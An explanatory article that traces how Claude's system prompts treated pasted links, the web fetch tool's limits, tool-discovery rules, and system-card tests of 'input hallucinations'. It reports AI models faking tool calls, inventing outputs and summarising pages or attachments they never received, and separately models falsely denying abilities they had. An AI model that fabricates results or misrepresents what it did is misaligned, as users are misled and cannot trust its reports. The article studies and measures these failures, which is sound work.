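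The rule on citations is ambiguous evidence of whether Anthropic was removing statements that search would make false. It was an obvious candidate for removal, yet a version of it stayed in the Sonnet 3.7 prompt and disappeared only with Claude 4 in May 2025, after search had arrived. But Anthropic had changed the wording, from Claude "doesn't have access to search or a database" in the Sonnet 3.5 prompt to what Claude cannot do "without access" to them in the Sonnet 3.7 prompt. The newer wording would cause less trouble once some chats had search, so Anthropic may have been preparing for it.

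The third possibility is that the instruction moved to a part of the prompt that Anthropic doesn't publish. Something similar seems to have happened to a later rule about when Claude could end a conversation with an abusive user, which appeared in the Fable 5 prompt but not in the published Fable 5.1 prompt. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described detailed rules and attributed them to one of the unpublished sections. That is only the model's own account, but Claude may still receive a line that is missing from the archive.

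This explanation is weaker for February 2025, because a rule about links would most naturally go with the instructions for search or page-fetching tools, and the apps did not yet have web search. Anthropic could have moved the rule to some other unpublished block, but there is no obvious reason to put a general statement about Claude's limits there. It seems more likely that Anthropic dropped the old rule in February and wrote new ones when the tools arrived.

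The most likely explanation combines parts of the first two. Anthropic was rewriting the prompt for a new model and could reconsider each line. If Sonnet 3.7 handled links reasonably well in testing, and search was only weeks away, there was little reason to keep the instruction about links. This is a guess, since Anthropic has not published its tests or drafts.

### How far the archive can be trusted

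The archive is good evidence that Anthropic used a particular text, but much weaker evidence that Claude received no other instruction. Anthropic now states on the index page that it publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in "some chats with web search turned off". Other chats, including all those with search turned on, use unpublished versions, some of which could contain a sentence about links.

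Even so, the published versions lack the instruction, so Anthropic evidently thinks Claude can manage without it in at least some chats with search turned off. Those are the chats where a warning that Claude cannot open links would be most likely to be true.

Publishing only one version also makes it harder to compare prompts over time. In September 2025, the published prompt for Sonnet 4.5 told Claude to search for current news without asking permission. The November entry for the same model told it to let users know that they could turn search on. It seems more likely that Anthropic had switched from publishing a prompt for chats with search to publishing one for chats without it than that it had changed its policy on searching. Such a switch cannot explain why the link instruction disappeared in February 2025, because there was no version with search at that time.

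The archive does not mark the removal. When Anthropic updates a model's prompt, it puts new wording in bold, as it did in September 2024 with two sentences about recent news. Bold text can't show deletions, and a new model's first prompt has no bold text to show how it differs from its predecessor's. A reader had to compare the Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7 prompts to find that the link instruction was gone.

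The archive has no entry older than 12 July 2024, so the only evidence for the wording between March and July is the sentence that Albert quoted in April. The July text is identical, so a change in between is unlikely. The archive also has no entry for Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle model of the original Claude 3 range. Albert referred only to "Claude", which leaves unclear which of the three models received the instruction in March. The short Haiku 3 prompt is a reason not to assume that all of them did.

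Prompts that users extract from the model can fill some of the gaps, but they are harder to verify. The May 2025 copy of the Sonnet 3.7 prompt came from Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who told Breunig that getting Claude to write it out involved "various complications" and that several files of the same prompt were circulating as a result. Anthropic has not confirmed the text. The copy is 16,739 words long, and Breunig estimates that nearly 80 percent of it concerns tools, which the published prompt for the same model hardly mentions.

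## How does Claude open links now, and what is it told about them?

When web search is on, the Claude apps can open most ordinary links. They use two tools, which Anthropic released several weeks apart. Web search runs a query and returns a ranked list of results. Web fetch, as Anthropic defines it for its desktop app, retrieves the contents of a specific URL, so it is the tool Claude needs to open a pasted link.

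### How the tools arrived

According to Anthropic's *Claude can now search the web* (2025), web search began on 20 March 2025 as a preview for paying users in the United States, who had to turn it on in their settings and choose Claude Sonnet 3.7. The announcement did not mention opening links that users supply. That ability came on 2 May, when Alex Albert said that people could drop a link into any chat and Claude would fetch the content. Willison (2025) quoted the statement the same day, before the change appeared in Anthropic's release notes.

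For about six weeks, Claude could search the web but apparently couldn't open a page that a user linked to. If Anthropic had kept the link instruction, it would still have been accurate about links, although Claude might sometimes have found the page by searching for the words in its URL.

Developers got the same abilities on a different schedule. The table combines the dates above with those in Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025) and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), which cover the API, and its *Release notes* (2026), which cover the apps.

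| Date | Product | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | API | Developers can supply the address of an image or PDF in place of the file |
| 20 March 2025 | Apps | Web search for paying users in the United States |
| 2 May 2025 | Apps | Web search for paying users worldwide; Claude fetches pasted links |
| 7 May 2025 | API | Web search tool |
| 27 May 2025 | Apps | Web search on all plans worldwide |
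| 10 September 2025 | API | Web fetch tool, in beta |
| 17 February 2026 | API | Web fetch leaves beta and can filter pages before Claude sees them |
| 16 September 2026 | Apps | A redesigned Claude begins to reach subscribers on the Pro and Max plans |

With the February 2025 change, a developer's program specified the document, and Claude received it along with the user's message. Claude did not use a tool or have to decide whether to open anything.

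In the apps, one switch controls both searching and fetching. Anthropic's *Enable and use web search*, a help page from October 2026, says that Claude can retrieve pages from specific URLs when "Web search" is on. On workplace plans, an account owner must allow search before anyone else can use it. The redesigned version has no switch, and Claude searches when it judges that searching would help.

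### From a pasted link to an answer

If a user with search turned on pastes the address of the Eastmere tram article and asks for the main points, Claude receives the address as text, as it would have in 2024. But its context now also contains descriptions of the tools it can call.

Claude has to decide whether to call a web tool. Anthropic's developer guide *Web fetch tool*, in its June 2026 version, gives examples of when Claude does and doesn't. Claude fetches the page when asked to summarise an article at a given address, but answers a general question about good practice in software design directly. If a user names a particular page without giving its address, such as a software project's introductory file, and both the search and fetch tools are available, Claude searches for the page and then fetches it.

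After Claude requests the Eastmere article, its reply pauses while Anthropic's server retrieves the page. The server then adds the page's address, title and text to the context, along with the time of retrieval. The text may come from a stored copy, so Claude could describe an earlier version of a page that changes often. Developers who use a recent version of the tool can require a fresh copy. The tool also retrieves PDFs, which Claude handles as though the user had attached them, according to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's guide *Web fetch 工具*.

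Anthropic estimates that an average web page adds about 2,500 tokens to the context and that a research paper in PDF form might add 125,000. Claude continues its reply with this text in its context. If it reports that the council voted nine to four, the figure should now come from the article, where the user can check it.

A reply is easier to check when it shows which passage it relies on. Search results always come with citations, but developers have to turn them on for fetched pages.

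When a fetch fails, Claude receives an error code in place of the page's text and continues its turn. In 2024, nothing in the context showed that the article was missing, which led to invented summaries, so the error code is an improvement. However, the API still reports that the overall request succeeded, so a developer's program that checks only that status will not detect the failure.

Since February 2026, developers have also been able to let Claude write a short program that filters a page before any of it enters the context. This saves a lot of tokens on long documents, but Claude sees only what the program kept. If the program kept only paragraphs containing the word "cost" and the article discussed the tram line's "budget", Claude could miss the relevant passage.

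### Which addresses Claude can open

The fetch tool accepts only addresses that have already appeared in certain parts of the conversation. In the API, these parts are the user's messages, results from the developer's own tools, and results from earlier searches and fetches. Claude cannot open an address that appears only in its own replies or in the system prompt. Anthropic restricts addresses for security, because an address can carry private information to whoever runs the site.

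The rule also limits how Claude can check its own citations. If Claude cites an article from memory and makes up a plausible URL, it cannot visit the URL to see whether the article exists. It has to search for the article, or the user has to paste the address back into the chat.

The apps are stricter. Willison (2026) reported in July that their fetch tool accepted only exact addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned. By then, Anthropic had stopped the tool from following links inside the pages it fetched. A user who shares a page of links and wants summaries of the linked articles may therefore have to paste each link separately, unless Claude can find the articles by searching.

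Some addresses fail even when the user supplies them. An address can be at most 250 characters long, and a newsletter link can exceed that once the sender adds tracking codes. Anthropic also blocks private addresses, such as those on a company's internal network. The tool rejects addresses that seem to contain a password or access key, unless it also appears in the system prompt or in what the user typed. Developers and organisations can restrict the tool to a list of approved sites or exclude particular ones.

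### Logins, blocked pages, scripts and length

Pages behind a login are a problem because the request comes from Anthropic's server rather than the user's signed-in browser. Some sites respond with an error. Others send a sign-in form as an ordinary web page, so the fetch succeeds and Claude receives the form's text. Anthropic's guide to the tool has no section on logins. An unofficial guide on Mintlify describes the separate fetch tool in Claude Code as unsuitable for pages behind logins or paywalls.

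Anthropic offers other ways to reach such pages. Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that can read, click and navigate websites alongside the user. Anthropic introduced it as an experiment in August 2025 and opened it to all paying subscribers that December. Connectors link Claude to particular services, and the one for Microsoft 365 can search a user's email and files. One of these may work for a private document that web fetch couldn't open.

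Many websites also have a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that particular programs should not visit. The November guide gives robots.txt as one reason the tool may refuse an address, and Willison's first experiments in May 2025 suggested that the apps obeyed it too. Because the file applies to automated visitors, a newspaper article can open normally for the user but not for Claude, which may confuse someone who has just read it.

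Pages built by scripts cause a less obvious failure. The server first sends a nearly empty outline, and JavaScript, a programming language that browsers run, fills in the rest. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that web fetch did not support these pages. Anthropic dropped the warning from the November version of the guide but did not say there that web fetch now supports them.

*Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, by rhyannonjoy, describes a test in which a long programming tutorial came back as only its title, a notice and a placeholder for a menu. The instructions for each programming language were missing because the page needed JavaScript to display them. The results come from one person and rely partly on Claude’s own description of what it received, but they fit Anthropic’s warning.

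Developers can set a rough limit on the number of tokens a page may add, and the tool cuts off any text beyond it. A long menu can use up that limit before the main text starts. When rhyannonjoy set the limit at 5,000 tokens, the text stopped partway through an address in the navigation menu, before the tutorial began. The documented result gives the page's address, content and retrieval time, but has no field to show that the tool cut the text.

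The limit does not apply to PDFs. If a PDF would take the conversation over the maximum size or number of pages, the tool returns an error. PDFs and images already in the conversation count towards that maximum, so removing some can make room for the new one.

On its help page, Anthropic warns free users of the apps that a long article enters the context in full and can use up much of their allowance. Its example is a 10,000-word article, which would be roughly 17,000 tokens. Anthropic does not say there whether the apps ever cut a page short.

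The sign-in form, the empty outline and the shortened text are the failures most likely to mislead Claude, because the tool reports success and returns some text instead of an error code, which would show that the page did not arrive. Claude has to notice that the text is not what the user meant.

### What happens with a video link

The old instruction is now more accurate about videos than about links. According to Anthropic, web fetch supports only text, HTML (the format of ordinary web pages) and PDF, so a direct link to a video file produces an error for an unsupported content type.

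Most video links lead to a web page with a player on it. If the site allows the fetch, Claude may receive the title, the description and perhaps some comments, or much less if scripts build the page. Anthropic's guide does not mention fetching transcripts, so Claude would get one only if it were part of the page's text. Fetching the page does not let Claude see the video or hear its sound.

A video's title and description can still be enough to produce a convincing summary, as a newspaper URL could be in 2023. If the page for a recorded lecture lists its topics, Claude can truthfully report them. But it can't know the lecturer's conclusions unless the description gives them or Claude finds a written account by searching.

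The release notes for the Claude apps from August 2025 to November 2026 do not list a feature for watching linked videos. Claude Meetings, which Anthropic began to test in November 2026, lets Claude join a live Google Meet call and take notes, but it does not help with a recording on a website. Claude in Chrome works with pages in the user's browser, so it might be able to read a transcript that a video site displays beside the player. For most people, the most reliable option is still the one advised in March 2024, which is to paste in the transcript, or a still image if the question is about what appears on screen.

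### What the published prompt says when search is off

The published Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026, which Anthropic uses in some chats with search off, doesn't mention opening links. It describes Claude's knowledge as reliable up to the end of May 2026. When an answer may have changed since then, Anthropic wants Claude to say so and direct the user to web search. Claude should also suggest turning on search when it isn't sure that something it remembers is true and relevant.

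These rules cover facts that Claude may have learned in training. A pasted link is different, because Claude has never received the page, whatever its age. The prompt lists web search among the features a user can switch on, but it doesn't mention web fetch or explain that the same switch lets Claude open links.

A good reply to the Eastmere link in such a chat would now be something like, "I haven't seen this article. If you turn on web search I can open the link, or you can paste the text here." Pasting the text is the 2024 advice. Turning on search is usually easier for the user, though it isn't possible for someone whose employer has not allowed it. To offer that option, Claude has to know that turning on search also lets it open links, which it cannot learn from the published prompt.

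The same prompt has a rule about children's medicines that is much closer to the old instruction. When someone asks about the dose of an over-the-counter medicine for a child, Claude should use web search, if available, to find the product's label. If it has no search tool or cannot find the label, it should not give a number from memory and should refer the person to the dosing chart on the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

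That rule applies whether search is on or off, and unlike the link instruction, it directly forbids unsupported details. Anthropic presumably took more care here because a wrong dose can harm a child, while an invented summary of a tram article is usually just a nuisance. A similar rule for links would be that Claude doesn't describe the contents of a page it hasn't received.

### Missing images, missing files and missing pages

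The published prompt contains one general warning about material that never arrived. It first covered missing images, and Anthropic later extended it to files. For Opus 5, Anthropic shortened the warning to one sentence ending "so Claude checks for itself".

Claude can read images and many kinds of file, and the file rule is a reminder that a particular one may not be there. Unlike the link instruction, the rule doesn't describe what Claude can do, so it stays true when Anthropic adds new tools. That may be part of the reason it has lasted through several models.

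It also leaves out what Claude should do after the check. Anthropic covered that step in another passage of the Opus 4.7 prompt of April 2026. Claude was to make a reasonable attempt at most requests without asking questions first, but to ask when it could not answer without missing information, for example when an attachment "isn't there". Anthropic did not include this passage in the Opus 5 prompt of November, which instructs Claude to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. Claude should still be able to work out that it must ask for a missing spreadsheet, but it no longer has the example.

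Neither version of the rule literally covers a pasted link, although a link to a PDF comes close, since the user may well think of the PDF as a file they have shared. A model that has learned the general lesson would still check its context for the article's text and tell the user that it found only the link.

But a link makes the check harder. When a user writes "see the attached photo" and attaches nothing, Claude has almost no information about the photo, whereas the Eastmere address gives it enough to begin a summary. If the page isn't in the conversation, Claude also has to check whether a tool can retrieve it, which the file rule doesn't cover. Anthropic has not published tests of whether the rule changes how Claude handles links.

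### What extracted prompts show about chats with search on

When search is on, the rules for using it are in the unpublished blocks that follow the core prompt. According to Fable 5.1's responses to Willison, these blocks include guidelines on web search and citation. The only evidence for the wording of such rules is extracted prompts, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

In May 2025 Willison counted 6,471 tokens of search instructions in an extracted prompt for Claude 4, roughly a hundred times the length of the old link instruction. Under these instructions, Claude was to answer from its own knowledge when the facts were stable, and to search when the information was recent, changing quickly or beyond its knowledge cutoff. Web fetch appears in the extracted rules mainly as part of research. In one example, about five searches and one fetch are suggested for a question about the next decision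 on American interest rates.

The passages Willison quotes from the extracted prompt include no rule for links that users paste. The developer guide gives the clearest public account of how Claude should treat these links, although Anthropic wrote it to explain the tool to programmers. Claude may follow the same approach in the apps because of its training, an unpublished tool description, or both.

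Two of the extracted rules still matter for someone who shares a link. One told Claude to leave out a source if it was not confident where a statement came from, and not to make one up. This is the closest the quoted text comes to a ban on inventing a page's contents, but the rule is about attributing claims to sources, so Claude could obey it and still describe a page it had not read.

The other rule, on copyright, barred Claude from writing long summaries that could replace the original. The extracted prompt defined "long" as 30 words or more. The rule applied to content from search results, but if Claude also applied it to fetched pages, a user who pasted a link to an article and asked for a full summary could have received a very short one, even though the page had loaded.

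Anthropic has since simplified at least some of this text. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares extracted prompts for two models that Anthropic released less than three months apart. The Fable 5 prompt recommended one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. The Fable 5.1 prompt leaves more to Claude's judgment, with an instruction to use as many calls as it needs to answer well, "and no more". Breunig suspects that the earlier model may have taken the numbers too literally.

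### One fixed statement or rules for each tool

Anyone could read the link instruction, which was about forty words long, and see what Claude was told about links and how it was supposed to respond when someone shared one. But after 2 May 2025, the instruction would have been false in every chat where Claude could fetch pages, so Anthropic would have had to remove it from those chats and keep it in the rest.

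The Opus 5 prompt has a small example of this difficulty. It tells Claude that it can search the online documentation for Claude Tag, a product for Slack, but a few lines later it says that Claude has no access to documentation. The first statement may well be true when search is on, but Anthropic published this prompt as one for chats with search off.

Keeping the rules with the tool avoids this problem. The fetch tool's description is present whenever the tool is, and both can be removed when the user turns search off. Anthropic can change the limits on addresses or the advice on searching without rewriting the core prompt. Developers benefit too, because a model with no built-in assumption about whether it can open links can adapt to whatever tools their software provides.

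Anthropic's advice on who should find a page has also changed. In 2024, Claude was supposed to ask the user to copy the text. In the Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic preferred Claude to use its tools rather than ask the person to look something up. This helps a user who pastes a link only if Claude recognises that it has a suitable tool, so Anthropic also told it in the same prompt to check for one before saying it can't do something.

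The newer design falls short in chats without the tool, because the tool's description is removed and no statement that Claude cannot open links replaces it. Claude has to infer this from the missing description, and chatbots failed to make that kind of inference when they summarised pages that did not exist. A conditional rule like the one for children's medicines would solve this in a sentence or two and would remain true in every chat.

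Anthropic also relies on the more general principle that Claude should be honest about what it did and did not do. This is one of the standards in Claude's new constitution, a statement of how Anthropic wants the model to behave, published in January 2026. Someone who receives a summary of a linked article will assume that Claude read the article, so a summary based only on the address misrepresents what Claude did, even if Claude never claims to have opened the link and every detail turns out to be right. Because Anthropic uses the constitution in training, the principle should also influence Claude in the API, where a developer may not have supplied a system prompt.

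## Does Claude now deny access that it has?

Claude can also make the opposite mistake, a false denial, telling the user it cannot do something its tools allow. For example, someone might paste the Eastmere link into a chat where Claude could fetch the page, and Claude might reply that it can't open links and ask for the text. Nobody appears to have published data on how often this happens. The best evidence that it has been a problem is indirect and comes from the instructions Anthropic wrote to prevent it.

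### Two ways to be wrong about 1,000 links

Suppose users paste 1,000 links into a version of Claude that has no tool for opening them, as in March 2024. If Claude always says it cannot open links, it is right every time. If it then gains a tool that can open 950 of the links, while the other 50 lead to blocked pages or dead addresses, the same reply is wrong 950 times.

| Claude's fixed answer | Wrong when it can open none | Wrong when it can open 950 |
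|---|---|---|
| "I can't open this link" | 0 | 950 |
| "I can open this link" | 1,000 | 50 |

The 950 is an invented figure. If Claude can open a share p of 1,000 links, always denying access produces 1,000p errors and always claiming access produces 1,000(1 − p), so denial produces fewer errors only when p is below one half.

A false claim of access can do more harm than a false denial, though, because it can leave the user believing an invented summary, while a false denial usually just means a minute of copying and pasting. But the blanket denial would be wrong about the 950 working links and would prevent only 50 false claims, so it would do less harm overall only if each false claim were more than 19 times as bad as each false denial.

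Once Claude has a fetch tool, it doesn't need a fixed answer about whether it can open links, because it can try the link and deny access only if the attempt fails. But this works only if Claude recognises that it has the tool.

### The overlap that began in November 2024

In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Users of Claude's desktop app could install small programs, called servers, and the app would then give Claude descriptions of the tools those servers offered. Anthropic wrote one of these servers, *mcp-server-fetch*. According to its package record (2025), it retrieves a web page, converts it to Markdown and lets the model read a long page in chunks.

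Anthropic kept the link instruction in its newest published prompt until February 2025, so for about three months a user could have connected a working fetch tool to a model instructed that it could not open URLs.

The desktop app probably had the same core prompt in 2024, but Anthropic's archive doesn't confirm this. In the older version of the archive, Anthropic described the prompts as those of the web interface and mobile apps. It mentioned the desktop apps only on its newer index page.

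The fetch tool's description is a strong sign that Anthropic expected a conflict. In it, Anthropic tells the model that it originally had no internet access and was advised to refuse and explain this to the user, but that the tool now gives it access. This almost directly answers the link instruction. The surviving copy of the description is undated, so the passage may not have been there from the first release, and Anthropic may also have had in mind a habit of refusing that Claude had learned in training.

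No dated report has turned up of Claude refusing to use a connected fetch tool during those months. The tool's description may have prevented refusals, or refusals may have gone unreported. Installing a server took some technical skill, so relatively few people could have noticed a refusal, and those who did could have repeated the request and named the tool.

Another passage in the October 2024 prompt for Sonnet 3.5 contained a narrower denial. If someone asked about computer use, in which Claude operates a computer by clicking and typing, Anthropic wanted Claude to explain that it couldn't do this "within this application" and to mention the test version for developers. That statement could stay true even if Claude gained the ability elsewhere. The link instruction had no such limit. Adding "within this application" still wouldn't have kept it accurate on the desktop once a user had added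 a fetch tool, because Claude could then open links in that same application.

### Tools that Claude cannot see at first

If no tool description in its context covers opening web pages, Claude can reasonably conclude that it has no such tool. Claude can't conclude this if some tools are deferred, meaning the software keeps their full definitions out of its context until Claude searches for them.

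Anthropic's developer guide *Tool search tool* describes the procedure. A developer supplies all the tool definitions but marks some to be loaded later. Claude initially sees only the search tool and any unmarked tools. When it needs another tool, it searches, and the API returns the three to five most relevant matches. Developers can choose whether searches use ordinary language or regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text.

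Deferring tools saves tokens. In an example from Anthropic's engineering blog, Claude searches for "github" and loads two tools for that code-hosting service, while more than 50 others for Slack, Jira and Google Drive stay out of the context. Deferring tools also improves accuracy, because a model gets worse at choosing the right tool when more than 30 to 50 are loaded at once, according to Anthropic's *tool search* guide for agent developers.

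How much Claude knows about a deferred tool before searching depends on the product. In the engineering example, the initial prompt leaves deferred tools out entirely, while the guide for agents describes a summary of what is available. *Claude Code defers most of its tool surface behind a search*, a personal note from 30 April 2026, reports that in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude knows a deferred tool's name but not how to call it. Web fetch was one of the deferred tools there. If Claude had judged its abilities only from the fully loaded tools, it would have concluded that it could not open a link, even though one search would have given it a tool to do so.

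Claude can also lose tools it has already found during a long session, because the agent software may shorten earlier messages to free space. Claude could then deny an ability it had used an hour before, unless it searched again.

Searching makes such mistakes less likely but cannot rule them out. If Claude used a regular expression to look for "browser" and the tool's name and description contained only "fetch" and "URL", the search would find no match. Claude might then tell the user that it could not open the page, even though it had checked.

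### The rule to check before denying

Anthropic addressed this in the Opus 4.7 prompt of 16 April 2026, in a section headed `capability_check`. Before concluding that it lacks a capability, Claude must call `tool_search` to see whether a suitable tool is "available but deferred". The examples are access to the person's location, memory, calendar, files and past conversations, and to "any external data", which seems to include web pages. Anthropic writes that a claim to have no access to something is "only correct after tool_search confirms no matching tool exists".

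The link instruction gave Claude a fixed conclusion. Under the 2026 rule, Claude follows a procedure and bases its conclusion on the result. Like the warning about missing files, this rule doesn't need to change when Anthropic adds tools.

The rule may have made little difference for links in the ordinary chat app. Two days after the prompt's date, Willison asked Claude to list its tools, and it named 23, including `web_fetch` and `web_search` as well as `tool_search`. If those tools were loaded from the start, Claude didn't need to search for them before opening a link.

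However, that list came from Claude and might include tools it had loaded while answering. An extracted prompt from the day before suggests this. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, an annotated copy that Anthropic has not confirmed, includes an example in which answering "did my team win last night" takes two tool searches, one to find the team and one to fetch the score. Willison's list already contained a sports data tool, so either Claude had just loaded it or the set of deferred tools differed between the two chats.

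The same extracted prompt corrects Claude even more directly in its section on past conversations, which describes two tools for searching them and instructs Claude to ignore any statement elsewhere in the context that it lacks access to them. Anthropic had done much the same in the description of the MCP fetch tool. In both cases, the instructions for a new tool had to overrule an older statement or belief about what Claude could not do.

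### Acting before asking

In a companion section of the Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to prefer using tools over asking the user, and to search again if the first results weren't relevant.

If a user shared the Eastmere link with Opus 4.7, Claude should fetch the article. If it saw no fetch tool, it should search for one. It should suggest turning on web search or ask for the text only if that search found nothing. Under the 2024 instruction, asking for the text was the first step.

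Anthropic applied the same order to actions. When someone asks Claude to add an item to the task manager Todoist, writing out the item for them to copy does not count as finishing the job. Claude must first look for a connected service that can add it. If there isn't one, Claude may offer the text, so the old copy-and-paste workaround remains a last resort here too.

The check is quick. The guide for agents mentions one extra exchange with the server the first time Claude discovers a tool. The extracted prompt's section on past chats says, "An unnecessary search is cheap; a missed one costs the person real effort." The same reasoning applies to links, since an unnecessary tool search delays the reply slightly, while a false denial leaves the user to do the work.

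### Which later prompts kept the rule

The rule remained after its original wording changed. The `tool_discovery` section of the extracted prompt of 17 April 2026 describes the list of tools Claude can see as "partial by design". A shorter version appears in the published prompt for the next Opus model, in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), and in the later entries of its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026).

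| Model | Date of prompt | Rule to search before denying |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Present, as `capability_check` |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (extracted) | 17 April 2026 | Present, as `tool_discovery` |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | Present, as `tool_discovery` |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Absent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30 October and 9 November 2026 | Present, as `tool_discovery` |
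| Claude Opus 5 | 30 October and 9 November 2026 | Absent |

In the new wording, Claude should call `tool_search` "before assuming a capability or piece of context is unavailable". The separate section on acting before asking is gone, but when a user mentions "my team" or "my location", Claude should still search for a tool rather than ask what they mean.

The two wordings were in use within a day of each other in April. They were probably used in different kinds of chat, since the extracted prompt came from a chat with web search on.

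As of 9 November, Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 4.7 included the rule, but its prompt for Opus 5 did not. A change in how the apps handled tools should affect both models, so the difference probably lies in the models. The table shows the rule in the prompts for the Claude 4 generation but not in those for the Claude 5 generation. This would fit the usual history of a hot-fix if training had taught the newer models to look for tools without a reminder.

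The rule could instead have moved to one of the unpublished blocks. Tool discovery wasn't among the blocks that Fable 5.1 named to Willison, but its list ended with "and so on". Some Opus 5 chats may also have no deferred tools, in which case they wouldn't need the rule. We can't tell from the published prompts which explanation is right.

### What user reports could show

There are also no verifiable, dated user reports from 2025 or 2026 of Claude refusing to open a link that it could have opened. Their absence is weak evidence about how often this happens, because a user who is told "I can't open links" may believe it, paste the text and never learn that the answer was wrong. An invented summary is easier to discover, since the user only has to open the page.

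Other complaints would be about denials that are correct. If web search is off, or an employer has not allowed it, Claude may be right that it cannot open a page, even though the user saw it open a similar one the day before. The reply may not help the user tell whether the denial is correct. In the Opus 4.8 prompt, Anthropic told Claude not to attribute its behaviour to its system prompt or internal mechanics, because users cannot see the prompt and find such explanations confusing. That is sensible for most conversations, but it removes a clue about where a refusal came from.

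Even a large collection of genuine cases would not show how often Claude wrongly denies access. A hundred confirmed false denials would be a rate of 1 in 1,000 if users had pasted 100,000 links that Claude could open, but 1 in 100,000 if they had pasted ten million. Anthropic does not publish the number of links users share, and people are much more likely to post about a refusal than about a link that opened normally.

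A useful report of a false denial would give the model, the date, whether web search was on, and the whole conversation, and would show that the fetch tool could open the same address at the time. A tester could also paste a fixed set of working links into new chats with the tool available and count the denials. Repeating the test without the tool and counting false claims of access would show whether a change that reduced one error had increased the other.

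## With no means of opening a link, does Claude still invent its contents?

Claude sometimes still invents a link's contents, though recent models seem to do so far less than those of late 2025. The best evidence is indirect, because it comes from tests in which Claude lacks a tool or a file rather than a web page.

There is even less evidence from the months when the link instruction was in force. No published figures show how much it helped in 2024, and the invented summaries that Willison and Treehouse recorded date from 2023, before Claude received the instruction.

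### Two sets of 500 prompts

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each major model. The honesty section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, covers factual questions and false premises but includes no test with missing tools or files. Two months later, the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, included a test for "input hallucinations", which are cases where Claude misdescribes its own context by claiming tools it lacks or inventing missing inputs.

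The test has two sets of 500 prompts. In the first set, the user asks Claude to run code, read a file, query a database or carry out a command on a computer, but Claude has no tool to do so, and the honest response is to explain this. In the second, something is missing from the prompt, such as an attachment the user mentions but hasn't included, an unfilled blank in a template, or an earlier conversation that never took place. Here, the honest response is to ask for the missing material.

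Anthropic describes these prompts only by type, so the examples here are invented. A prompt in the first set might be "Run this script and tell me what it prints", and one in the second might be "Summarise the attached lease", with no lease attached.

Anthropic's May 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 gives the scoring rule for the first set. A reply counts as a hallucination if it both leads the user to believe that a tool ran and makes up the output, so Claude could pass by admitting that it couldn't run the script and then guessing what it would print. The link instruction similarly left room for Claude to say that it couldn't open a link and then guess its contents.

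In the same card, Anthropic renamed the test "missing-context hallucinations". The prompts are probably the same, because the scores Anthropic gave for Mythos Preview in June match those from April to the nearest percent.

The table shows how often each model hallucinated. The figures for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The others come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card that includes numbers from Anthropic's charts. For some of the older models, the summary gives only the best earlier score, so the table gives only a lower bound on their rates.

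| Model | Date | Faked the use of a missing tool | Invented missing material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 38% | 19% or more |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 65% | 19% or more |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 74% | 19% or more |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 38% or more | 19% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 15% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 11% | 8% |
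| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 13% | 18% |

The 74 percent for Opus 4.6 is not an estimate of how often it hallucinated in ordinary use, because Anthropic chose prompts on which that model tended to hallucinate. Suppose Anthropic had tried 10,000 requests and Opus 4.6 had failed on 500, or 5 percent. A test made up of only those 500 would show a much higher failure rate. Anthropic does not report how many prompts it tried and discarded.

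Even on prompts chosen this way, Opus 4.6 replied honestly about a quarter of the time. This can happen because a model's replies vary between attempts, so it can fail on a prompt once and pass later.

The choice of prompts may also have made Opus 4.5 look worse, if it shared some of its successor's weaknesses. The fall from 65 or 74 percent to 5 percent therefore probably exaggerates the improvement. But Anthropic also saw a change when it read the replies. Earlier models frequently wrote fake tool calls and results, as if a database or a computer had responded. Mythos Preview consistently told the user that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command for the user to run.

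The equivalent for a link would be a fake request to a fetch tool, followed by a made-up article. This could be worse than an ordinary invented summary, because the made-up article would become part of the conversation, and Claude might treat it as the real text when answering later questions.

### The setback in June 2026

Mythos 5 invented missing material about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners, but released the same underlying model to the public, with extra safeguards, as Fable 5.

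The difference is too large to be chance. If a model hallucinates on a share p of n prompts, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 prompts and one reply to each, the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points for Mythos 5 and 2.5 for Opus 4.8. The true rates would be roughly 15 to 21 percent and 6.5 to 11.5 percent. By the same calculation, the differences between Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on missing material could easily be due to chance, and Anthropic notes that their confidence intervals overlap.

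When a tool was missing, Opus 4.8 did clearly better than the other three recent models. Mythos 5 was roughly level with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. So the new model's problem was mainly with material the user had not supplied.

Anthropic links the setback to Mythos 5's general readiness to answer. On factual questions without web access, Mythos 5 answered more often than Opus 4.8, which tended to decline when uncertain. Mythos 5 got more questions right as a result, but Anthropic thinks the same tendency led it to make things up when the material wasn't there.

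That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully account for Mythos Preview, which had the best score of any model on missing material even though it gave wrong answers about as often as Mythos 5 on three of the four factual tests. Evidently, a model can risk wrong answers to factual questions and still detect that an attachment is missing.

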